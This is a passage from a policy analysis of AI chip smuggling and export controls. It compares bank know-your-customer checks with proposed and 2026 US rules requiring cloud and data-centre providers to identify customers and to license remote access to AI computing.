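C4ADS's September 2026 report, by contrast, counted only documented cases. Besides the 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought, it found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of a typical eight-chip server.

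At the prices in the Supermicro case, Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth nearly $12 billion, almost 900 times the value of the shipments C4ADS found. The results are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and it considers its findings almost certainly too low. Its method misses shipments under false labels, so C4ADS tends to find small traders who saw no need to hide what they were sending. The advantage of this method is that each entry is a recorded shipment, whereas most of Epoch AI's total is inferred.

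Customs totals can reveal trade that the descriptions of individual shipments conceal. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports. At Supermicro prices, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because an importer in China has less reason to hide the servers than an exporter in Malaysia does.

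Ordinary differences in record-keeping could also explain the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade data. Chinese customs generally record where goods were made. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to Hong Kong and a trader then sends it to Shenzhen, China may count it as Malaysian while Malaysia counts it as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. Epoch AI says only that the data is "consistent with" more than $3 billion worth of smuggling.

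### Why the cases give no failure rate

We can learn very little from the known cases about how often screening fails, because very different failure rates can produce the same number of known cases. Suppose forbidden buyers place 1,000 orders in a year, screening stops 900, and investigators later discover a quarter of the 100 that get through. The public learns of 25 failures. It would also learn of 25 if forbidden buyers placed only 100 orders, screening stopped none, and investigators again discovered a quarter, even though the failure rate would be 100% instead of 10%.

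The record also gives a distorted picture of which failures are most common. Insiders who plan a fraud send messages and move money, which prosecutors can use as evidence. A salesman who never asks who the end user is leaves much less evidence, and may have broken no law. The table therefore probably overrepresents insider cases and underrepresents sellers who check only the first buyer.

Random inspections would give a better estimate of how much got through. If BIS or a manufacturer picked 300 past deliveries at random and could not account for 15 of them, the best estimate would be that 5% of all deliveries had gone missing, with a range of roughly 3% to 8%. Some tax authorities estimate evasion this way. Inspectors who visit only suspicious customers can recover more servers per visit, but their results can't be applied to other customers.

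Inspections would still not show how many bad orders screening had prevented. To measure that, sellers would have to report the orders they refuse, and someone would have to check what the buyers did next. Supermicro's records, for example, would show a successful refusal of Megaspeed even if Megaspeed then got the servers through the Japanese company.

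## What know-your-customer checks have achieved in banking

Nobody has measured how often chip sellers let forbidden buyers through, but researchers have run similar tests on financial firms, which have had to check their customers for decades. Banking rules are also the model for proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers. Customer checks in finance have worked well in a few places that enforce them strictly. Elsewhere firms often do them badly, and there is little evidence that they have reduced crime.

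### What a bank has to find out

Suppose Merle Cloud, the hypothetical Singapore company in which a Beijing firm holds an indirect stake, opens an account at an American bank. The bank confirms from the incorporation papers that Merle exists, and then has to identify its beneficial owners. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites a US Treasury definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it.

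Mr Ho, with 55%, clearly counts. Redcliff, the Beijing firm, has an economic share of 27%. If one person owns all of Redcliff, that person also counts. If two people own half each, each has 13.5% of Merle, which is too little to count, and a bank that looked only at shareholdings would record only Mr Ho. The chip rules depend instead on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a compute provider couldn't just copy a bank's form.

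The bank next rates Merle's risk. Having a large shareholder in the Cayman Islands would probably give Merle a high rating, and the bank would ask where the shareholder's money comes from. The bank then keeps monitoring the account. If Merle said its income would be rent from local start-ups, and $40 million then arrives from a trading company in Hong Kong, someone at the bank should ask why. If the answer is poor, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, without telling Merle.

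Banks took the reporting rules seriously only once penalties became likely. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid the reports. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

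Most countries now have similar rules because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989. It writes the international standards, assesses how well countries apply them and publishes lists of those that fall short.

### Asking for an anonymous company

Company-formation agents set up companies for customers, often online and for a few hundred dollars. If the agent never learns who the customer is, the police may have no way of finding out later. To see how many agents would ask for identification, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries for *Global Shell Games*. In each email, they said they wanted confidentiality and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed.

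The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, the customer lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement, a combination that should have suggested bribery. In a third, the customer worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, which was a sign of possible terrorist financing under international guidance. In other versions, the customer mentioned the rules or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

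In 48% of replies, the agents did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of a passport or similar document), and in 22% they asked for none at all. In many of the other replies, the agents simply refused the business, so the remaining 52% cannot all be counted as proper checks. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives a breakdown and the results of a second round a decade later. The table converts its figures into shares of the replies.

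| Agent's reply | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified identification | 25% | 14% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 26% | 23% |
| Asked for no identification | 22% | 26% |
| Refused the customer | 27% | 37% |

The two rounds used different pools of agents, so small differences between their results mean little. The share of replies that offered a company without proper identification barely changed, at 48% and 49%. But in the second round more agents refused the customer and fewer carried out a full check. Refusing is cheaper than checking, but it also excludes honest customers.

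Agents barely reacted to signs of corruption. In the international sample, they offered a company without identification in response to 8.7% of the baseline emails and 8.9% of the emails suggesting bribery. They were warier of the supposed charity consultant, making such offers in response to 5.4% of those emails. Telling agents about the FATF's rules made little difference. But among American agents, mentioning that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rules cut the rate of such offers from 11.1% to 7.6%, which suggests that they cared more about their own tax authority than about an international standard-setter.

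A determined customer can also keep emailing agents until one asks for no documents. At the overall international rate of 8.4%, this would take about 12 emails on average. If each agent decided independently, 30 emails would give a 93% chance of finding at least one such agent. Someone looking for a careless compute provider could do the same, though there are fewer providers to try.

About 60% of the emails got no reply. Most of these agents do not seem to have been refusing the request, because more than 90% of them also ignored a harmless message asking whether they were still taking customers. The table may still understate how well the system worked, because the researchers never bought a company, and some agents who asked for nothing by email might have wanted a passport before completing the sale.

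The best evidence that checks can work comes from comparing countries. A customer had to approach about 25 agents in tax havens to find one who wanted no documents, but only about eight in rich countries. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered to act without documents, while 41.5% of the agents who replied in the separate US sample did. Several of the places with near-perfect records regulated their agents, whereas the United States did not require agents to be licensed.

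In a related experiment, banks did little better than agents. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. The banks hardly distinguished between them, or between customers offering more and less money, so greed does not explain the result well. The researchers suggest that banks follow routines, whoever the customer is.

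### TD Bank's unwatched payments

In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after drug traffickers and other criminals moved money through its American accounts. US prosecutors said three networks moved $670 million. Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* gives the amount as $670 billion, which appears to be a mistake.

The bank had a compliance department and software for spotting suspicious payments, but prosecutors said the software skipped whole categories of transaction, including most cheques and domestic electronic transfers. Between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank failed to monitor about 92% of its transaction volume, worth some $18.3 trillion. Managers also tightly limited spending. One launderer gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, so the bank also had a problem with insiders, as Supermicro allegedly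 did.

TD Bank had a monitoring system, but the system had a gap in its coverage. An inspector would have found the gap by asking what share of payments the system examined, not just whether the bank had one. The equivalent question for a compute provider is what share of its rented chip-hours goes to customers whose owners it has verified.

### How much criminal money gets stopped

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) concludes that the whole anti-money laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to figures from the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar intercepted.

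Pol admits that the data are poor. Nobody has a reliable figure for criminal income, and much of it never needs laundering, because a street dealer can spend cash on food and rent. Even if only a third of the $3 trillion went through the financial system, the intercepted share would be only 0.3%. Cost estimates are also uncertain. Egan and Heim cite a global figure of $274 billion for 2022 from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance products.

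A more serious objection is that recovering money is only one purpose of the checks. If a trafficker gives up because no bank will open an account, the authorities recover nothing, so the success doesn't appear in Pol's figure. The 0.1% is therefore a poor measure of deterrence, though it is fair evidence that criminals rarely lose much to confiscation.

Long-term trends don't show whether the checks have reduced laundering either. The criminologists Peter Reuter and Mirko Nazzari reviewed the evidence and found no sign of a decline since 1989, according to Maryland Today, although banks' reports had helped the police catch drug dealers. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, also writes that governments have not meaningfully curtailed laundering, and that its scale still fits the old estimates of 2 to 5% of world GDP. But laundering could fall a lot as a share of GDP and still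 be within that range. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, explains that counting suspicious activity reports doesn't help, because a rise could mean more laundering or better detection.

Some economists avoid this problem by studying what happens when a government or the FATF puts pressure on particular places. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Fracassi, Roukny and a co-author, uses differences in when the FATF assessed each country. It found that the assessments raised the detection of laundering cases by 37% but had no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. *Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) found that deposits fell in Colombian areas with a lot of drug trafficking after the government tightened the rules. The tighter rules evidently kept some money out of the banks, but they also reduced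 lending in other areas.

Money that leaves one channel may turn up in another. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* describes growth in cash-heavy businesses with few workers and high revenues after crackdowns on offshore centres, which suggests some of the illicit activity moved back home. A possible parallel in the chip trade is the order that Supermicro's co-founder allegedly arranged through a Japanese company after his own firm had blocked Megaspeed.

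### Registers of owners

To check what Merle says about its owners, a bank needs another source to compare it with. Many governments have set up registers of beneficial owners for this purpose, but these are of limited use if nobody verifies the entries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues point out that Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". In November 2025, Britain began requiring company directors and owners to prove their identity. That should remove invented people, but Mr Ho could pass the check with his own passport, and it would not reveal that he was holding shares for Redcliff.

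The United States has largely abandoned its attempt at a register of company owners. From January 2024 it required many companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 an interim Treasury rule exempted all companies formed in the United States, including the American subsidiaries of foreign firms. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report. The register would have been little help to cloud companies anyway, because it was meant only for the authorities and for financial institutions that had their customer's consent.

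Compute providers therefore have to get most ownership information from the customer. Egan and Heim expect this to be easy, since companies already have to give it to their banks. Companies probably do have the papers, but if Mr Ho used his to deceive Merle's bank, he can give the same ones to the cloud company.

### Where compute providers differ from banks

A compute provider has a much easier task than a bank in one respect, because it has few large customers. If a bank has ten million customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers, a test that is right 99% of the time flags 990 launderers and about 100,000 innocent people, so about 99 out of every 100 alarms are false. If a compute provider has 200 large customers, two of them forbidden, the same test produces about four alarms, and about half are correct. The provider could also investigate all 200 by hand.

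A compute provider can afford to investigate a large customer because large rentals are expensive. At the price assumed earlier for the 300 servers in Malaysia, about $3.5 million a month, a $20,000 investigation would cost less than 1% of the first month's bill. A bank can't spend that much on an ordinary account. Maryland Today describes a retired woman whose bank closed her account over a suspicious $10,000 deposit, although she was a victim of identity theft. It took 16 months to clear her name. A compute provider has less excuse for treating a customer that way, but it may still turn away a small start-up from Malaysia because that is cheaper than checking it.

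Computing is also easier to measure than the harm from a payment. A bank can see that $1 million has arrived but may be unable to tell whether it came from legal trade or drug sales. A computing provider already bills by the chip-hour, and export controls often depend more on who the customer is than on why it wants the computing. This makes better detection more valuable than it has been in banking. Cutting off a forbidden user directly stops the computing, whereas catching a launderer may do little to reduce drug trafficking. However, a bank can sometimes freeze the money it finds, while a computing customer may have copied the model before the provider cuts it off.

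Banks have a big advantage in shared information. FinCEN receives reports from many banks, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim would like compute providers to share information too, to spot customers who split a large project among several providers, but they warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

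Smaller computing providers would probably find the checks hardest to pay for. Agca, Slutzky and Zeume found in *The Weight of Compliance* that tougher enforcement in the United States raised costs disproportionately for small banks, which shrank while large ones grew in the areas most exposed to laundering. Fewer providers would be easier to supervise, unless customers moved to countries that required no checks.

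BIS is also untested as a supervisor of remote access. It has long policed exports of goods, but its rule on remote access took effect only on 19 November 2026, so it is too early to say how often it will inspect data centres or how readily it will impose fines. Even bank examiners, with decades of experience, allowed TD Bank's gaps to persist for years. Early compliance figures may not be very informative, since American banks largely ignored their reporting duty for 13 years before a penalty changed their behaviour.

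## Proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers

In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked how cloud companies identified new customers. The department summarised the answers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Companies had no standard practice, but they normally required an email address and a means of payment. Those details are enough to bill a customer, but they don't show who owns it or where its headquarters are.

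The 2024 document proposed legally requiring cloud companies to find out more about their customers. By then Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two policy researchers, had published a scheme designed for AI computing. Later that year, they and six co-authors described a wider role for providers.

| Question | Egan and Heim, with their comment to BIS | Heim and colleagues | Department of Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
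| Who must check? | Providers with enough AI chips to train a leading model | The same, including AI companies that run their own data centres | American providers and their foreign resellers |
| Whom? | Very large customers and their owners | Very large customers, American ones included | All foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners |
| Above what amount? | The computing used to train GPT-4; later 10²⁶ operations | The level of the most advanced models | None for identity checks; a later rule would set one for training reports |
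| What do they record? | Identity, owners, directors, purpose and amount of use | Identity and amount of use | Identity, owners, payment details and log-in addresses |
| Whom do they tell? | Commerce, about high-risk customers | The authorities, as the law requires | Commerce, about large training runs |
| What can they cut off? | Customers who break the rules or fail the checks | Customers or computing jobs that break the rules | Foreign users or countries Commerce names, and careless resellers |
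| What is the penalty? | Fines, with no amount given | Mainly loss of access for the customer | Fines, and prison for deliberate violations |

### Checking only the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed detailed checks on very few customers. Their scheme would apply once a customer's total computing use, calculated from billing records, reached the amount used to train the leading models of 2023.

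Two months later, in their comment to BIS, Heim and Egan backed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden had used in an executive order that October. This is about five times outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. They calculated that a training run of this size would take 48,000 H100 chips 60 days and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. At $2, the price assumed earlier for Malaysia, it would cost about $140 million.

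A customer with 300 eight-chip H100 servers would need more than three years to reach that threshold. Ignoring such a customer makes sense if the aim is to find the developers of the most powerful models, but it leaves a large gap in export control, because a Chinese company needs a licence to take delivery of even one of those servers.

Egan and Heim argued that small rentals are less worrying than small purchases, because a buyer can combine many small shipments into a cluster that no provider can switch off. They therefore proposed to begin by denying above-threshold computing only to organisations on the Entity List, and opposed banning whole countries. That argument rested partly on their judgement that the models of 2023 had not yet proved to be a significant national-security risk, so applying it to today's models would require a new assessment of that risk.

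Under their scheme, a provider would track the total computing each customer had used, including test runs as well as the final one, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. At 100%, it would cut off any customer that had not completed the checks. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much computing as the final run needs, so many developers would reach the threshold well before they finished a model whose final run was that large.

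A customer could avoid a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by splitting the work evenly among five providers, since each would see only 20% of the total and none would raise a warning. Heim and Egan suggest that providers compare their customers through private set intersection, which finds the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This would work if the customer used the same identity with every provider, but not if it used a different company for each account.

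They also want providers to tell Commerce every six months how much computing power customers in each region are renting. A sudden rise in small rentals to China could be a sign that developers there were splitting up their work. But a Chinese company renting through a Singapore subsidiary would probably add to Singapore's total.

Above the threshold, a provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of owners and key staff. It would ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it, and it would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include unclear funding, log-ins from a country of concern, or large amounts of data going there. The provider would find the last two in its own records.

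#### Who would set the threshold

Any fixed threshold would soon need to be revised. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to double every six to 12 months. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow between eightfold and 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold would cover more and more companies. But better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

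Egan and Heim therefore wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, and a group of technical experts to help keep the scheme up to date. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, could set up the group with members from companies, government and universities. The argument for the group is that providers know far more about their machines than officials do, so without independent advice the government would depend on the companies it regulates to say what is feasible.

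Outside experts would reduce that dependence but not end it, because many of the people who understand large AI clusters work for the companies that own them. A cloud company would benefit from a threshold that exempts most of its customers. The group could guard against bias by publishing its reasoning and its members' financial interests.

The paper suggests spot checks and rewards for employees who report violations, to find providers that ignore the rules. Drawing on the early history of bank reporting, it also recommends that regulators impose substantial fines for deliberate violations.

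### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues place identity checks within a larger set of duties. They compare compute providers to airlines, which protect their aircraft, keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding to some people. In the same way, a provider would have four roles:

- As a securer, it would protect its customers' AI models from theft and attack.
- As a record keeper, it would note who used how much computing.
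- As a verifier, it would confirm customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run had passed a legal threshold.
- As an enforcer, it would refuse or withdraw computing from customers who broke the rules.

The four roles require different amounts of trust in the provider. Enforcement requires more than record keeping, which mostly means keeping billing data, because an enforcer can stop a company's work and many AI companies rent from cloud companies that compete with them. A customer cut off by mistake would need a quick way to appeal to someone other than the provider.

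The proposal would extend the checks to American customers, since a dangerous model could as easily come from an American developer. This would also help with export controls, because a front company may be registered in Delaware. The proposal would cover companies' use of their own computing power as well, so that a developer couldn't escape the rules by owning its data centre.

### The Commerce proposal of January 2024

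The Commerce proposal began as a measure against hackers who rented American servers, attacked someone and moved to other servers before investigators could identify them. In January 2021 President Trump ordered Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added stricter duties for foreign resellers and a requirement to report the training of large AI models. BIS published a draft covering both orders on 29 January 2024.

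The draft was therefore not an export control. A provider that correctly identified its customer as a Chinese bank could have kept serving it unless Commerce had separately restricted that customer or its country.

The proposed rule would have applied to American providers and American resellers, but not to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A Malaysian operator that owned its NVIDIA servers would also have been outside the rule. But if it resold an American provider's computing, it would have had to check its customers as a foreign reseller.

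#### Identity checks

Identity checks would have applied to every foreign account, however small, including free trials. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number, its means and source of payment, and where it would use the service. The provider would also have had to record the IP address, date and time of each log-in. If the customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify and verify its beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership and "substantial control" tests as in banking.

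Each provider could have chosen its own methods as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

The draft did not require providers to record where a customer's ultimate parent was headquartered, so for chip controls it had the same gap as a bank's form. If the customer was a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company with a thousand small shareholders, the provider might record only a Singaporean manager who exercised control. A question about the parent's headquarters would have been easy to add.

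If a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the other duties would not have applied. Providers would have had to make reasonable efforts to confirm this, since anyone who wanted to avoid the checks would have had a reason to claim it.

#### Resellers and training reports

Foreign resellers would have had to make the same checks, and the American provider would have been responsible for ensuring they did. The provider would have sent Commerce a yearly certification for each reseller. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

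This would have partly solved the problem of customers hidden behind a reseller, because the reseller would have known each customer's name and investigators could have asked for it. But the provider would ordinarily have received a description of the reseller's checks and some statistics, not its customer list, so it still could not have noticed the same laboratory renting through three of its resellers.

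Large training runs were the exception. A provider that knew a foreign customer was going to train a sufficiently powerful model would have had to tell Commerce within 15 days who the customer was, roughly how many operations the run would take, and when it would start and finish. Resellers would have reported through their provider. The draft defined "knowledge" as export law does, and left the threshold for which models counted to a later rule.

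A report would not have stopped a training run, but Commerce could have stopped one by prohibiting or restricting accounts for a particular foreign user, or for users in a country with many hackers. The draft gave providers at least 180 days before they had to act on such an order, enough time for a customer to complete two 90-day training runs.

The maximum civil penalty would have been the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Deliberate violations could have brought a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A company with a strong programme against abuse could have asked to be excused from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

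#### What happened to it

Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the draft. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not finalised, based on a copy collected in March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the main basis for the reseller and training provisions. The basic identity checks rest on Trump's 2021 order, so Commerce could in principle still finalise them.

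### Bills in Congress and laws elsewhere

The Remote Access Security Act would instead let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology, much as it does for exports. BIS would decide by regulation matters the bill does not specify, such as which identity documents a provider must collect and how much computing a customer may use. The bill would still lead to customer checks indirectly, because a provider that needs a licence to serve some customers has to work out which ones they are.

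International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported on 12 November that the House of Representatives had passed the bill. It still needs the Senate's approval to become law. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department has meanwhile restricted remote access through its own rule. A statute would still be useful, because BIS spent years advising companies that renting out computing was not an export.

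A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, is much weaker. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, House members from different parties, introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce. Gottheimer said that companies needed "legal clarity" to report. The bill might therefore help providers that already suspect misuse but worry about disclosing a customer's information, though it would not make reluctant providers look for misuse.

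In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but the resulting duties fall on the company that develops the model, not the one that rents out the chips.

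### Objections and replies

Many of the recorded objections come from the 2021 consultation, which drew 21 comments on the plan for identity checks before Biden's order expanded it. BIS later said that the 2024 draft incorporated many of the comments.

Some commenters thought that hackers were clever enough to get past the checks. Commerce offered no real rebuttal, and the experiments with shell companies and banks suggest that the commenters were at least partly right about routine checks. Egan and Heim have a better answer for AI computing. They expect so few customers to rent on a very large scale that government investigators could examine suspicious ones themselves. Such investigations wouldn't help with the thousands of small accounts that Commerce also wanted to cover.

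Cost was a more common complaint. Commerce estimated that its proposal would cost the industry between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies it would affect. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecoms resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing.

The cost per customer is more informative. Commerce assumed that collecting and verifying a customer's details would take 20 minutes and cost $39. It expected each company to open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed this check, which looks very low for the largest cloud companies. A company that had to check a million accounts would pay $39 million. Twenty minutes is too short to trace an owner through a holding company in the Cayman Islands, so the estimate is plausible only for simple checks.

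Heim and Egan reply that their scheme would cost little because it would cover few customers. Financial firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022, but they have to check every customer. A cloud customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run can absorb the cost of an investigation. Heim and Egan also address the objection that providers already examine such large customers. Some do, they say, but a legal duty would make the checks consistent and give the government the results. The argument is convincing if the threshold is high, but less so if it is low enough to cover a customer renting a few hundred servers.

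Resellers are difficult to cover because a provider has to supervise companies in other countries. Commerce assumed that each provider would need 120 hours of a manager's time to explain the rules to its foreign resellers. It used the same figure for every provider because it did not know how many resellers each one had. It asked for comments on the contractual problems of dropping a reseller, and expected to give providers up to a year to prepare. A provider with hundreds of small resellers might reasonably decide to keep only the largest, which would make supervision easier but hurt honest local businesses.

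Commenters warned that restrictions on particular users or countries would also drive cloud customers to providers based outside the United States. Commerce replied that it would consider the harm to American companies before imposing any restrictions. Heim and Egan think few customers would move at first, because some have to keep data in a particular country and others need a data centre nearby for speed. They are more worried about the long term, when American companies might even transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners.

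The proposed remedy is for other countries to adopt the same checks, with Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore among the first to approach. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips from countries or companies that refused. That threat gives Washington more influence over foreign cloud providers than over most foreign businesses, because the providers need American-designed chips to compete. Its influence would weaken if Chinese chips became good enough to replace American ones.

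Privacy is the hardest objection to answer fully. Semafor reported in September 2023 that critics thought a reporting duty could become a surveillance programme if the government designed it carelessly. The researchers reply that providers can measure computing use from information they already hold, without opening customers' files. Commerce would have required providers to protect the records and limit access to staff who needed them.

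These replies address privacy concerns about the content of a customer's work better than concerns about its movements. A record of where and when each log-in happens can reveal where a company's engineers are and when they travel. But it also helps expose disguised customers, so dropping it from the rule would protect privacy but make those customers harder to detect. One compromise would be to keep detailed logs only for customers who rent large numbers of AI chips.

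Semafor also pointed out a conflict of interest. Microsoft rents out computing and has invested heavily in OpenAI, so it might end up reporting to the government on a start-up that uses its cloud to build a rival to ChatGPT. Microsoft would know how many chips the start-up was using in any case, but under Egan and Heim's scheme it would also learn the project's purpose. The customer could instead report the purpose directly to the Commerce Department, and the provider would confirm only the customer's identity and the amount of computing.

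## The 2026 United States rule on overseas data centres

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have made American cloud companies identify every foreign customer, but it left out foreign operators that own their servers. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers fewer customers but more providers. It applies to data centres abroad, whoever owns them, that rent out large amounts of AI computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can regulate a Malaysian or Japanese operator because the operator's chips remain subject to US export controls after delivery.

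The rule uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) chips for what earlier rules called AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it is following the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule applies whether or not a model is more intelligent than people.

### Who needs a licence, and when

BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a seller needs a licence for the chips if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS will decide applications case by case. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position without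 entirely overturning it.

CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the restriction applies to data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, but the rule's text covers data centres "wherever located". A data centre in Virginia still appears to be outside the control, because chips that stay in the United States are never exported. The Remote Access Security Act would therefore still be useful if Congress wanted to restrict rentals from American data centres.

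Suppose an Osaka operator called Kitahama Hosting buys a hundred servers when it has no Chinese tenants and expects none. The server maker needs no licence. Six months later, Kitahama rents them all to Osier Labs, the Dublin start-up whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Kitahama now needs a licence, although the servers haven't moved, because export law can treat a new use of goods already abroad as a transfer. The duty to get one falls on the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale, so Kitahama couldn't avoid it by selling the servers to a new owner first.

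Companies couldn't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product either. Some US controls stop applying when American parts make up only a small share of a foreign-made machine's value, but Morrison Foerster says companies can't rely on this allowance if they know the chips are going to a prohibited use.

### What a provider has to find out

The control covers indirect access, but it depends on knowledge, in the broad sense that export law gives the word. If Kitahama leases its servers to a Singapore reseller that sublets them to Osier, Kitahama is still providing computing power to Osier. But Kitahama may know only about the reseller, and if it has no reason to suspect that anyone else is involved, it doesn't have the knowledge that would trigger the licence requirement.

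To address this gap, BIS tells data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This amounts to a know-your-customer duty attached to a licence requirement.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) points out that the checks are wider than the headquarters test for the licence. If Merle Cloud, the hypothetical Singapore company, wanted to rent from Kitahama, Kitahama would have to look for the stake in Merle that Redcliff, the Beijing firm, holds through the Cayman Islands. It wouldn't need a licence if Mr Ho really owned his majority and ran Merle from Singapore. But finding Redcliff's stake would give Kitahama a reason to ask whether Mr Ho was holding his shares for someone else.

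A provider must also know what some of its tenants are doing. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media company shows next. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption comes with conditions, but it will be hard to police, because a tenant could later use the same chips to train a language model. A provider that can't see its tenant's code and data would have to rely heavily on the tenant's word. A Chinese company could also move its recommender systems abroad under the exemption and use the chips this frees at home for something else.

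### How many chips the threshold allows

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Data sheets often list twice that speed, which assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, but TPP doesn't count this shortcut.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
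|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | About 2,400 | 301 |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | About 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | About 330 | 42 |

A January licensing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) offers a partial check on the H100 figure. It gives the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, and the H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory.

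Whichever chips a tenant rents, 12 million TPP is equivalent to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. A training run that achieved 40% of that speed for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a ninth of outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute, and about 2% of the 10²⁶ operations at which Heim and Egan proposed to start detailed customer checks. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the 760 H100s for 90 days would cost about $3.3 million.

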